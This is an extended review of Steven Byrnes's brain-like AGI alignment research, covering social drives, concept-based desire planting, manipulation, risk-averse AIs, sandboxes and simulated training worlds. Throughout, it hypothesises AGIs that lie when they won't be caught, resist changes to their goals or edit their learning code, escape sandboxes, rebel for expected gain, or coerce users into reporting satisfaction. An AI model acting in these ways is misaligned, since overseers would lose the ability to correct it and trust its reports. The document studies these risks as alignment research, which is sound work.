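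Byrnes thinks pride already works this way in people. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might be sure he could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan immediately feels bad, even though the real Hugh would be impressed later. Alex could still go ahead if he had strong enough reasons, so this feeling influences his decision but doesn't guarantee honesty.

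Demski identified two problems with turning this into an AGI. An AGI would consider too many plans for a human to check, so it would need a learned stand-in for the supervisor, and the stand-in could be wrong. The supervisor might also be unable to judge a plan that used unknown physics. A reader added that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for building such an AGI. He wants to understand how some people act on a principle when nobody will find out, or when the people they care about will despise them for it.

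### What should the AGI want?

The July notes assume that someone has already built a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI and that the programmers have asked Byrnes what reward function to use. In this scenario, computing requirements are low, other groups are probably a few months to two years behind, and attempts to pause AI have failed. Byrnes expects this situation to end in human extinction and is looking for the plan least likely to fail.

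Any plan has to meet three constraints:

- **Technical.** Developers must be able to give the AGI the intended motivation, and it must last.
- **Strategic.** Within months, the AGI must help make the world safe from other groups' misaligned superintelligences. An AGI that safely cured cancer would be welcome, but the next group's AGI could still kill everyone.
- **Social.** The plan must be ethical and sound reasonable enough that people will carry it out, including programmers who think the risk of extinction is nonsense.

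He compares four motivations against them.

| What the AGI wants | Can developers produce it? | Would it deal with the danger? | Would people agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To understand the situation and explain the options | Perhaps, through pride in honesty | Only if people believe it and act | Probably |
| To solve one self-contained technical problem | No easier than the first | He knows of no problem that would be enough | Not if the solution is drastic |
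| To work out what to do and do it alone | Harder, since its idea of a good future must be right | Yes | Maybe, if they don't expect it to take control |
| To help people with whatever they are doing | Harder, since it may flatter or brainwash them | Only if those people are working on the danger | No verdict |

He prefers the first plan, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". The AGI would have read-only access to books and websites, think about how to protect the world from rogue superintelligence, and tell people its conclusions, even unwelcome ones. He writes "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the other plans seem worse to him.

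The second motivation shows why. Some people suggest asking an AGI to work out how to copy human minds into computers, so that trustworthy people could think faster. If nobody had scanned a human brain by then, the AGI might have to invent nanobots that could enter a brain and record trillions of synapses within a couple of years at most. Byrnes calls this a long shot, and says a truth-seeking AGI could itself recommend the project if it was a good idea.

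The nerd plan could fail because the AGI is wrong, gets stuck, or is right but ignored, especially if the only effective response is drastic. Extraordinary success at forecasting or mathematics might get people to listen. Superhuman persuasion might too, but it would make a misaligned version far more dangerous. The plan also fails if the AGI cares so much about the future that it escapes and acts alone, or so little that it works on the wrong things. Byrnes thinks there is a workable level of concern between these extremes because some people have it.

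### How to make an AGI proud of being honest

An AGI could come to take pride in something in two ways, which Byrnes illustrates with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" pathway, Bob admires people who love wine and wants to be like them. In the "desire-first" pathway, he first loves wine, then comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and so feels proud to be someone they would admire.

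The person-first pathway is easier to explain, and developers could choose whom the AGI admires, but they couldn't easily choose what it learns from that person. Hugh's approval depends on how the AGI comes across, so he may sometimes approve when it wasn't honest. Seeming honest is therefore easier to learn than being honest, and the AGI might end up willing to lie for praise. In March, Byrnes attributed Alex's honesty to admiration for Hugh, but by July he doubted that admiration would reliably make an AGI honest.

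Byrnes would rather start with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These wouldn't make an AGI safe, since any goal-seeking agent benefits from understanding its surroundings. He hopes they would lead it to admire people who think clearly, and then to take pride in being clear and honest with others. He believes his own scruples about honesty developed this way. He admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar, and one person's account of his own motives is weak evidence.

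He also isn't sure how the last step works, which he sees as an important and fairly concrete question. He used to think enthusiasts assume everyone else shares their interests, so they imagine other people's approval whenever they talk about those interests. A clever AGI would notice that this assumption was false, and its pride might disappear. He now suspects the two kinds of thought interfere with each other directly, which would be more stable.

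### Training, and why a loving family isn't enough

The drives need something to work on. Byrnes breaks the task of building them in into three parts:

1. The AGI needs concepts for human emotions that the reward code can find. It could have emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others, as people do. Or it could watch people until it had learned the concepts, and programmers could then use interpretability tools to find and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second option.
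2. It has to use those concepts when it thinks about people. Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and voices, and a small reward for paying attention to people would help.
3. The resulting thoughts have to trigger the rewards. Watching videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward requires someone to react to the AGI, so it would also need live conversations.

The detectors affect whom the AGI cares about. If they miss people, the AGI may be as indifferent to people as most humans are to bacteria. If they respond too widely, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A reader pointed out that its concern might also fade with distance, so that it looked after one country and neglected the rest. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans and rely on people to ask for animals to be treated well, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks people treat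 animals badly now.

Raising an AGI in a loving family may not be a substitute for giving it human-like social drives. Byrnes notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and the stories often end with someone losing a limb. Children respond to affection because they have drives that make it matter to them. Without similar drives, an AGI might learn exactly what its family wanted and not care. The effects of its upbringing could also fade once it left home.

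Upbringing still matters. Children who grew up in severely neglectful orphanages show how much harm a lack of normal care can do, and an AGI might take irreversible actions before later experience could correct a bad start. But a human-style childhood could be impractically slow. At 1,000 times human speed, an AGI could live through 20 years in about a week. If its training included 5,000 hours of real-time conversation with people, those conversations alone would take 30 weeks, and developers might need many attempts. Ten copies could each talk to a different person and then combine what they had learned, cutting the time to three weeks, though they might learn somewhat less. Byrnes suggests using mostly videos, which developers can speed up and label to show which characters deserve admiration.

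### Would the drives survive great power?

At the end of 2025, Byrnes said his biggest concern about this approach was that social instincts might work well only at human speed, in a human society with some balance of power. In the notes, he argues both the pessimist's and the optimist's side.

The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would stop it from telling them. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. People also tend to start behaving strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power.

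The optimist replies that some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. Byrnes also dreads being caught in a lie even when nobody would mind, yet he will happily annoy people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about what others think. On power, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of it in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

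Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly. The example of a single politician is weak support, because he still had rivals and voters. The example of the cartoon character is better, because it shows that approval can matter to someone with no prospect of receiving it. But it doesn't show how long such a motive would last in a mind that never met an equal.

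The two drives could also conflict. For example, an AGI that wanted both to maximise pleasure and to follow society's norms could gradually shift the norms until they allowed the heroin drips. The optimist expects the AGI's better side to notice and object. He adds that infinitely strong sympathy would override every other motive and infinitely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. That doesn't quite follow, because the AGI might switch abruptly from one extreme to the other, or a strength that was safe at first might become dangerous as the AGI grew more capable. Byrnes grants that the argument isn't conclusive and that he doesn't know the right strength.

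### Can anyone define manipulation?

A clear rule against manipulating people would block that gradual shift. In his May post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes looked for such a rule and concluded that there probably isn't one. "Corrigibility" in the title means being helpful and open to correction.

He thinks the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's will has no causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. But everyone's desires have causes, and an AGI that understood people well would see them. It might then find no sharp line between advising someone and manipulating them. Humans already blur that line by calling their own influence "inspiration" or "leadership".

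Several technical definitions have problems. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, suggested penalising an AI for any change it made to what people want, as a stopgap. Byrnes objected that even true information can change what people want, though he later said he might have overstated how bad the idea was.

Jacob Cannell argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that much of what people value comes from empowerment, roughly their ability to bring about what they want. Byrnes takes Cannell to be suggesting that an AGI could learn what it means for itself to be manipulated and apply that to humans. But an AGI that wanted paperclips would resist manipulation only to protect that goal, whereas people are still finding out what they want.

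Another option is an AGI that doesn't care what people conclude after talking to it. That would rule out Byrnes's favourite, since a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands.

One commenter argued that a good definition of manipulation must exist, because a general intelligence divides its goals into subgoals and couldn't function if its parts manipulated one another. Byrnes answered that the brain doesn't have such separate parts. For example, someone drying a sweater for a party still has the party at the back of their mind. The commenter replied that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. The argument gives a reason to keep looking for a definition but, as the commenter admitted, doesn't supply one.

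### Fixed values or changing ones

Even if developers got the drives right at the start, they would still have to decide whether the AGI's values should keep changing. Making a rule such as "torture is bad" permanent would prevent moral progress, and the rule could stop working if technology or the AGI's understanding changed radically. But without any permanent rules, developers couldn't predict what the AGI would eventually want.

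The same choice comes up in training. Suppose the AGI is trained on a signal from a system that detects happiness in people's faces. If the AGI keeps learning from that signal, it may be misled once people can alter their faces or brains at will. But if it stops, what it learned earlier may lose its meaning as its idea of a person changes.

Byrnes used to go back and forth between the two options, rejecting each in turn. He now leans towards letting values and training continue to change, since human societies already do this and an AGI could plan ahead to protect what it cares about. The nerd plan would also delay some of the upheaval, because the AGI would start by thinking and talking, without deploying new technology. But he worries that philosophical reflection alone could greatly change the AGI's concepts.

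In an earlier discussion, a reader pointed out a weakness in the comparison with human societies. Later generations have been able to undo most of their predecessors' mistakes, but if one superintelligence controlled the future, there might be nobody left to undo its mistakes. Byrnes agrees that this would be a single point of failure, but he accepts the risk because he doubts that anyone can avoid such a situation.

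### Paying a cautious AI

The idea of making an AI cautious and paying it to cooperate came up again in the comments on the July notes. The reader who raised it drew on *Risk-Averse AIs*, by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. This approach would avoid the hard task of specifying good values, and the reader thought developers could add it to existing training methods with little extra effort.

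Byrnes asked how such an AI would help against another company's rogue superintelligence. In his example, the AI receives $500 if people accept its advice, and it has three options. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of ruling the universe and a 50% chance of getting nothing. It can give pleasing but useless advice, take the $500 and let the rogue AI destroy it later. Or it can give honest advice that people may reject.

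Made-up satisfaction scores show the difficulty. Let ruling the universe be worth 1, getting paid and surviving 0.95, getting paid and then destroyed 0.8, and losing everything 0. If people accept honest advice with probability p, the averages are:

- rebelling: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- pleasing advice: 0.8
- honest advice: 0.95p

Honest advice beats rebellion only if p is above about 53%, and beats pleasing advice only if p is above about 84%. The same caution that discourages the AI from rebelling also makes it prefer the safe reward for telling people what they want to hear.

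The reader replied that people could let the AI act without approving each step, which would bring its chance of success close to 100%. The reader also proposed again that an automated account guarantee its pay. Byrnes answered that an AI with that much freedom would no longer need to rebel, because it could leave. With a hundred copies earning money around the world, it would have little reason to care about $500 from its developers. The reader disagreed, arguing that this type of AI makes the same choices about risk however rich it is.

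The reader is right about the mathematics, but a takeover would still become attractive once it was likely enough to succeed. Caution might therefore become less useful as an AI grows stronger and has less reason to fear failure. The reader conceded that Byrnes had found a flaw, and that the plan would fail if attackers had a large enough advantage over defenders.

### Solving the whole problem

The last project on Byrnes's list, which he set himself for 2026, is to join the separate pieces into one plausible plan. He wanted to write pseudocode, a readable outline of a program, for reward functions and training environments. He also wanted to work out which parts developers could test in advance and how the plan would fit into a sensible wider strategy. A proof that no solution exists would count as progress too.

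The July notes contain no pseudocode, and Byrnes says they are very far from a complete plan, which would include a list of its assumptions, a test for each one and extra protection against outcomes involving extreme suffering. But trying to combine the pieces has already revealed a conflict that work on any one of them might have missed. The AGI he favours has to care what people believe, and he has no reliable way to stop it from manipulating them.

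His next step is to study personality. He thinks genes that make particular drives stronger or weaker explain much of why some people seek the truth and others say what their listeners want to hear. If he could trace how the strength of these drives shapes adult character, developers might learn how strong to make each drive in an AGI. A reader who had looked into this warned that research linking personality to genes or the brain is sparse and scattered, so he might have to start almost from scratch and could find nothing.

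## Shaping an AGI's goals through its learned concepts

Copying human drives would shape an AGI's goals only indirectly, whereas on the controlled route the designers choose the goal themselves. An AGI with enough exposure to human life and language will have learned concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and human flourishing, because it needs them to understand what people say. The designers would find one of these concepts in the AGI's world-model, make the AGI want it very strongly, and hope that this desire survived its later learning.

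Byrnes turned the idea into a procedure in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but it was the best he could suggest if somebody published a working algorithm for dangerous brain-like AGI the next day.

### Planting a desire

Brains attach value to concepts, even when the concept is something like the moon, which makes little sense to call good or bad because it is neither an action nor a state of the world. Byrnes gives the example of someone who hears the coolest person they know say the moon is wonderful, and becomes a devoted moon fan. The fan might collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and try to stop a villain from blowing up the moon. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would plausibly attach value to concepts too.

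In his simple model, the value of a thought is the average of the values of its concepts, weighted by each concept's share of the thought. Suppose "moon" is worth 10 and "poster on a wall" is worth 1. A thought that is 60% moon and 40% poster then has a value of 6.4. Before the person became a fan, when the moon was worth 0, the same thought had a value of 0.4. Changing the moon's value therefore changes the value of every thought that involves the moon.

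Developers would make a similar change to an AGI:

1. They train it in the usual way until it understands people well enough to have a concept of human flourishing.
2. They look for that concept in its world-model. One crude method is to play it videos and record what becomes active when a character says "human flourishing".
3. They use interpretability tools to check that this pattern stands for human flourishing and not for, say, a person in a video saying those words.
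4. They edit the value function to give the concept an extremely high value, and perhaps set everything else to zero.

Later learning must not displace the new desire. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests altering the learning algorithm so that the desire can't fade and no other desire can become comparably strong. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar plan in 2022, though he expected an AI's beliefs and desires to be mixed in one learned structure.

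The developers also have to make the edit after the AGI understands human flourishing but before it is willing and able to resist. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points, and suggests that isolating the AGI or starting it on passive prediction could help.

An AGI that valued only human flourishing could still want to recharge its batteries. If flourishing has a value of 100 and makes up a tenth of the thought "I'll recharge so I can help people flourish", that thought has a value of 10, which is enough to make it appealing. In practice, no agent could plan every routine action this way, so the AGI would also have to learn to like useful steps for their own sake, as a person might come to like keeping a to-do list. This creates a new risk. The code wouldn't mark which values were means and which were ends, so the AGI might decide on reflection that it cared more about the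 means. Byrnes hopes that flourishing would remain the AGI's strongest value because a means gains less value than the end it serves.

The AGI could also edit itself to falsely believe that people were flourishing, much as a moon fan could respond to the villain by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and deciding that it was the moon. Byrnes expects the AGI to reject this plan, as the moon fan would, because it would judge the plan by its current goals, just as the agent judges "edit the program" with its current scoring program.

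A reader replied that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject a substance that only makes their muscles look bigger, and people who value harmony often avoid every argument and leave the conflict unresolved. Someone who has mistaken the paper for the moon will also resist correction, because saving a paper circle is much easier than saving the real moon. Current values therefore protect a mistaken concept as firmly as a sound one, which makes the check in step 3 especially important.

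### Wanting to be honest oneself

Byrnes chose human flourishing mainly as a placeholder, partly because an AGI could learn it by watching people. Honesty and helpfulness are harder to instil. A video can teach an AGI what it looks like when Alice deceives Bob, but developers want the AGI to dislike being the one who deceives. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem.

To find the pattern for "I am being honest", developers would have to observe the AGI while it was sincerely honest, but its behaviour might look the same if it were only waiting for a chance to deceive them. Developers could let the AGI act and then label its actions themselves, but some of those actions might be dangerous. They would also label a lie correctly only if they noticed it, and rewarding the AGI for its behaviour has the same problem.

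One reader suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself, since people learn about themselves partly from how their friends describe them. The AGI would then aim to act so that people watching it would call it honest. This might give the AGI a usable concept of itself. But its goal would still depend on what observers thought, so a lie that fooled them would count as honesty.

Byrnes wants first-person motives despite the difficulty, because he thinks they would make an AGI more cautious. If it minded causing harm much more than it minded harm happening, it would tend to do nothing when in doubt. He thinks responsibility for causing harm is fairly hard to argue away. For example, someone who built a robot to rob banks wouldn't convince anyone, including themselves, that the robot was to blame.

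The designers could also give the AGI several desires, using a separate Thought Assessor for each, but they would then need a safe way to combine the scores. Suppose one plan scores 1 on each of four safety measures, while another scores −5 on three of them and 100 on the fourth. Adding the scores gives the first plan 4 and the second 85, so the AGI would choose the plan that scores badly on three of the four measures. If the designers capped every score at 2, the second plan would get −13. Byrnes favours a limit of this kind but has no firm view on the details.

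### Helping a believer in a false god

Suppose an AGI wants to be helpful and meets a religious fundamentalist who believes in a false god. Would it be helpful to talk the person out of the belief? Byrnes says that depends on what "helpful" means, because deconverting someone fits some of the word's associations well and others badly.

More training examples may not settle the matter. Suppose the AGI's concept of helping combines two associations, giving people what they want and leaving them with true beliefs, with weights that add up to 1. Showing a traveller to the right platform scores 1 on both, so the total is 1 whatever the weights. Deconverting the believer scores −1 on wants and +1 on truth, so the total is +0.4 if truth has a weight of 0.7 and wants 0.3, but −0.4 if the weights are reversed. Thousands of ordinary cases would fit both versions of the concept equally well.

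The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this problem concept extrapolation. An AGI capable of inventing new technology would keep creating cases nobody had considered. If it single-mindedly pursued its original concept of human flourishing, it might stop society from ever changing, because change would make the world match that concept less well. It might even replace people with an endless version of the computer game The Sims, if that matched the concept better than anything it could achieve with real people.

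Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral feelings, so the concept seems to apply correctly to new cases. An AGI without human social instincts would have only its learned associations to judge by.

Some people object that language models already give sensible answers about bizarre science-fiction scenarios. Byrnes replies that the models are already familiar with such scenarios, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects the future to contain things as unfamiliar to us as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

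A reader of *Perils* questioned whether moral judgement depends so heavily on innate instincts. For most of history, people with the same instincts saw slaves suffer and didn't object. Later generations extended their compassion through culture and argument, and the reader thought an AGI could learn morality in a similar way. This is a good reason to doubt that innate drives settle every new case. But an AGI could learn a culture's moral beliefs without caring about them, so developers would still need a way to turn those beliefs into desires.

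### What the AGI should do when it isn't sure

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could monitor an AGI's thoughts and detect when its concepts were breaking down, but he has no good answer to what should happen next.

The AGI could treat every doubtful plan as bad, but it might then do nothing at all. That would be harmless except where inaction is dangerous, such as when controlling a falling aeroplane. Byrnes would accept a first AGI that sometimes froze, as long as it could still do valuable work, such as designing a safer successor. But if it froze all the time, developers would turn its caution down until it became useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough.

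The monitor could instead pause the AGI and let programmers work out what it was thinking and decide how good the plan was. Byrnes doubts that they could keep up. If an AGI ran at 1,000 times human speed and met one doubtful case per day of its own time, the programmers would have to judge about 40 cases an hour. The AGI's thoughts might also be very hard to interpret, unlike a confusing photograph, which programmers could judge by looking at it.

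A helpful person wants to ask when they aren't sure, so they don't need a monitor. An AGI with the same desire could use its full intelligence to recognise doubtful cases and explain them. But the concept of asking when unsure has its own edge cases. For example, the supervisor might be drunk or confused, or the AGI might ask a leading question. The AGI's caution would also depend on its motives, even though caution was supposed to protect people if those motives went wrong. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a desire to be helpful would lead an AGI to correct flaws in that desire.

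Another possibility is to base the AGI's goal on a concept with no borderline cases. Byrnes says the concept would have to stay precise in every future the AGI could create, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other groups' rogue AGIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three conditions. For instance, the amount of diamond in the universe is fairly precise, but an AGI that cared only about diamonds would have no reason to spare people.

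### Proving what a concept refers to

Developers would have more confidence in a desire they planted in an AGI if they could prove what it referred to. The AGI's goals will be about entries in its world-model, so proving a theorem about those goals requires a rigorous account of what the entries mean. The world-model will also keep growing while people develop that account.

Some researchers would treat the world as objects in three-dimensional space, define those objects precisely and make the AGI use the same definitions. Byrnes doubts that this would cover honesty, daytime or the efficiency of a solar cell. A proponent replied that one can handle solar cell efficiency by defining a panel as an object and asking how much power it would produce in standard sunlight. This approach could also stop an AGI from confusing happy people with pictures of happy people. But the proponent conceded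 that a precise definition of honesty might be impossible, and that the AGI probably wouldn't recognise a human mind running on a computer as a person unless programmers told it to.

In Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, a concept can be information shared by separate parts of the world, not only an object with a location. For example, a light meter outside his house and another outside his office usually agree, and the information they share is "daytime". If the world contains many such patterns, humans and AGIs might independently learn the same concepts. A mathematical definition of these patterns could then help developers recognise them inside an AGI. In a related theory called condensation, the mathematician Sam Eisenstat studies how to organise information into concepts efficiently, and when two systems that do so will form matching concepts.

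Byrnes and Wentworth disagree about how far shared concepts would help. Wentworth compares an AGI's new concepts to snow, which someone from a desert can understand once they see it. Byrnes responds with the example of an "em", a human mind copied into a computer. A person can understand what an em is without knowing whether to care about it. To decide, they would draw analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and see how they felt. Byrnes thinks an AGI that could do this would already have human-like social instincts. Wentworth thinks the AGI would only need to predict what a human would conclude, and he tentatively expects human values to be separable from the rest of human reasoning. If Wentworth is right, designers could give a controlled AGI a model of human judgement to consult without giving it human drives.

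Natural abstractions also have to remain applicable as the world changes. To judge a new technology, the AGI has to imagine the world after people have adopted it, and that world might have different natural concepts from ours.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has worked on getting an AI to report what it knows. In its best-known example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Developers want the AI to report the theft. But if they train it on human answers, it may learn to predict what a person watching the camera would say. Such an AI would give the same answers as one that reports what it knows, until the people are fooled. The centre has since looked for mathematical explanations of how a network produces its outputs, which might distinguish the two kinds of AI.

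In 2024, David Dalrymple and other researchers proposed a different approach called guaranteed safe AI. People would supply a model of the world and a definition of safety, and a verifier would check the AI's proposed actions against both. This could reduce the need to interpret the AI's own world-model. However, the guarantee would be only as good as the model people supplied, and a proof that an action was safe wouldn't reveal the AI's goals. Byrnes considers all of this work at least vaguely relevant, but he hasn't found a version that he is convinced is a complete path to alignment.

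### A knowledge base that people can read

Byrnes also wants people to build a huge, open-source model of the world that humans can read. He first raised the idea in *Let's buy out Cyc, for use in AGI interpretability systems*, which proposed paying a company to release an existing one.

Cyc is a database of common sense. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began it with Mary Shepherd in 1984, "knowing we had little chance of success" (Lenat, 1995). Its staff entered facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that Isaac Newton is dead, that an apple falls when someone lets go of it and that an apple isn't bigger than a person (*An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, MIT Technology Review, 2016). Byrnes says the work took more than 1,000 person-years.

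Byrnes suggests giving an AGI perhaps 30,000 extra Thought Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, to show programmers roughly what it was thinking about. Their outputs wouldn't affect its rewards. A dictionary word can have dozens of meanings, so a database such as Cyc could supply more precise labels. As Byrnes understands it, Cyc gives each meaning its own entry, so "Friend" in the Quaker sense, for example, would be separate from an ordinary friend.

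The database could also help check those labels. Suppose researchers think they have found an AGI's concepts of "air" and "screen door". Cyc might contain the fact that air can pass through a screen door, and researchers could test whether the AGI's world-model is consistent with it. If many such facts were consistent, the labels would probably be right. Researchers could recheck the labels in any area where the facts didn't fit.

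Byrnes guessed that buying Cyc would cost tens of millions of dollars, based on annual revenue of about $5 million, a figure he had not checked. A reader estimated $25 million and argued that the money would be better spent on existing language models, which can generate knowledge bases themselves. Byrnes now calls his original post badly outdated and has no attachment to Cyc. He would be happy for machine learning to do the job better and more cheaply.

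He himself is 50% doubtful that an excellent knowledge base would make much difference to future AGI programmers. It might help them find the AGI's concept of honesty, but it would help less with ideas the AGI had invented, because a database of human concepts wouldn't contain them.

### Under-sculpting and over-sculpting

Whether an AGI's desires should keep changing is a separate question from what it wants today. Byrnes uses "sculpting" to mean the process by which rewards gradually shape a learner's desires. For example, someone who enjoys a new activity may come to want to do it again, whereas hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only their beliefs.

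Over-sculpting happens when rewards shape an AGI's desires so thoroughly that the desires match the reward function, including all its loopholes. For example, an AI might threaten its user into reporting satisfaction. Under-sculpting happens when this shaping stops too early or changes the desires too little. The AGI's desires then depend on accidents of its early training, or on concepts that stop making sense as it learns more.

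Stopping all sculpting at a fixed time wouldn't solve this. Programmers often stop training a network early, before it starts fitting the noise in its data. That works when the network learns the right pattern first, but an AGI might learn the wrong lesson first. Byrnes expects it to learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead", because people get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them.

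The AGI might also stop its goals from changing by avoiding experiences that would change them, or even by editing its own learning code. This would be good if its goals were already good, but otherwise it would prevent developers from correcting them. Byrnes thinks AGIs will resist changes to their goals by default, just as someone in the middle of a long disarmament campaign would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. He doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older.

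Byrnes once saw the controlled and social-instinct routes as separate plans, but he now places them on a spectrum according to how far rewards keep reshaping desires. The mediocre plan is at the under-sculpting extreme, because developers insert a desire directly and then stop rewards from overriding it. An agent that pursued every loophole in its reward function would be at the other extreme. Human social instincts lie between them, since in his theory the predictor behind compassion updates only when another person is present.

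The spectrum may not have a safe middle. A reader pointed out that an AGI could have both problems at once, with some desires fitted to loopholes and others stuck on outdated concepts. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

### Would the planted desire last?

The mediocre plan requires less interpretability work than fully understanding an AGI would. Researchers could ignore most of the AGI's world-model and concentrate on one concept and whatever affects it. But a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts, so its meaning could change even if nobody edited it directly. If an AGI revised its idea of what a person is, its concept of human flourishing would change too. One successful check before the edit wouldn't be enough, and repeated checks would face the problems of scale and speed that make Byrnes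 wary of relying on interpretability in general.

This clash with continuous learning is Byrnes's greatest concern, and it has made him more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. By contrast, *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) describes the plan as one of two especially practical ones that deserve more attention.

The AGI's motivation would also be unlike that of any person or animal. Even a person who loves the moon still wants food and friends, whereas the AGI's other desires would start at zero or gradually fade. Byrnes says he therefore has no point of reference for guessing what else might go wrong. Developers could make the AGI less strange by keeping more of its original desires, but those might compete with the planted one.

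Researchers also disagree about how bad a failure would be. Some expect an AGI whose concepts broke down to wipe out humanity. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to produce a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the first view because he thinks many everyday ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts that a better understanding would destroy. He admits this is more an impression than an argument.

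## Sandboxes, simulated worlds and small experiments

Whichever route developers choose, they must start with an AGI that doesn't yet have the goals they want. Its world-model and Thought Assessors learn from scratch, so at first it has no concept of a person and no reason to care about one. Byrnes expects an "infant AGI" to thrash around at best, and at worst to make dangerous plans against people while its developers are still trying to shape its desires.

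He therefore wants somebody to build the secure sandbox on his list, which would be cut off from the internet. Engineers could start now, before any brain-like AGI exists.

### A secure place to learn

Byrnes asks for sandbox software that is extremely secure, rich in features, easy to use and compatible with large-scale machine learning. Ease of use matters because developers in a hurry may skip a sandbox that slows them down. The software also has to be ready early, since nobody will want to spend a year building it after they have a promising AGI.

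No sandbox is perfect. A capable AGI might find a flaw in the software or persuade an operator to let it out. An imperfect sandbox is still better than none, and it would be most useful early in training, when the AGI is least able to escape. An AGI must eventually affect the outside world to be useful, and a sandbox can't make it safe at that point. Sandboxing can only give developers time to work on the AGI's motives and some chance to notice if they have gone wrong.

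The project doesn't depend on Byrnes's theory of the brain. Researchers in AI control, who look for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems' motives are bad, want secure sandboxes too.

### Raising agents in simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell proposes a much more ambitious use for sandboxes. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), which he shortens to "LOVE in a simbox is all you need", he suggests raising whole societies of agents in virtual worlds. Designers would look for the kinds of mind that grow up to care about others, improve on them and try again with more capable agents.

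Each agent would develop in roughly this way:

1. It starts out selfish. Curiosity and a drive for empowerment, meaning control over its own future, push it to explore and learn.
2. It learns to predict the other agents around it, which requires learning what they want.
3. A connection forms between those predictions and the agent's own motives, so that it begins to want what the others want, or to want them to be empowered.
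4. This concern gradually takes over from the selfish drives, and the adult agent is altruistic.

The third step raises the symbol grounding problem again, because nobody can know in advance where the agent will store its predictions about what others want. Cannell proposes "correlation-guided proxy matching", which starts with a crude innate circuit that responds to roughly the same thing as a concept the agent will learn later. The two tend to be active together, and this correlation identifies the learned concept so that the innate circuit can connect to it. Byrnes thinks this is very much on the right track, and his Thought Assessors work in a similar way.

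Cannell also suggests that designers could take a shortcut unavailable to evolution by training one agent, using interpretability tools to find the circuits that represent what others want, and building those circuits into the next agent as its innate proxy. Byrnes calls this a perfectly good idea that might not work.

The simplest simulated world could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be realistic fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology. Agents would have practical reasons to work out how the magic works, so designers could see how inventive the agents were without teaching them real engineering.

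Panels of people would watch the agents and score how well they treated one another. The agents wouldn't know about the scores or learn from them, so they would have no reason to fake good behavior. The judges could also read the agents' thoughts. In the most advanced test, one agent would gain enough power to decide how its world ends. It could either die to revive the other agents and empower them permanently, or keep power forever and leave them dead. Designers could then copy the losing agents out of several such worlds and ask them which world they would rather live in.

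All of this depends on the agents not knowing that they are in a simulation. Cannell would raise them without concepts such as computation, and compares them to a genius born in a village in 400 BCE, who might at best become a Plato. He worries more about religion, because an agent that expected a god to reward good behaviour after death might behave well for that reason alone, which would spoil the test. Designers would have to write belief systems without divine judgement, and he takes some encouragement from Greek philosophy and Confucianism.

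He thinks the extra cost could be low. Developers normally do many exploratory training runs to produce an advanced system. If they did all of those in simulations, they might need only one more run outside the simulations at the end.

Hiding the scores from agents removes one incentive to deceive, but the designers still use the scores to decide which designs to keep, so over many rounds they could select designs that are good at impressing judges. Reading the agents' thoughts would help, though Cannell concedes that checking every important decision this way may take too many resources. He also expects scores to rise and fall as agents grow, since even very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. A designer who saw a selfish young agent would have to decide whether to wait for it to mature.

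### Would it be enough to empower people?

The "E" in LOVE offers a way to avoid specifying human values. Instrumental convergence usually makes AIs more dangerous, since power helps with almost any long-term goal, but Cannell wants to use it to benefit people. An AGI that sought power for humanity wouldn't need to know exactly what people wanted, because they could use the power to get it.

Researchers often measure empowerment by how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. In a world without chance, this comes to:

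empowerment = log₂(number of different futures the agent can bring about)

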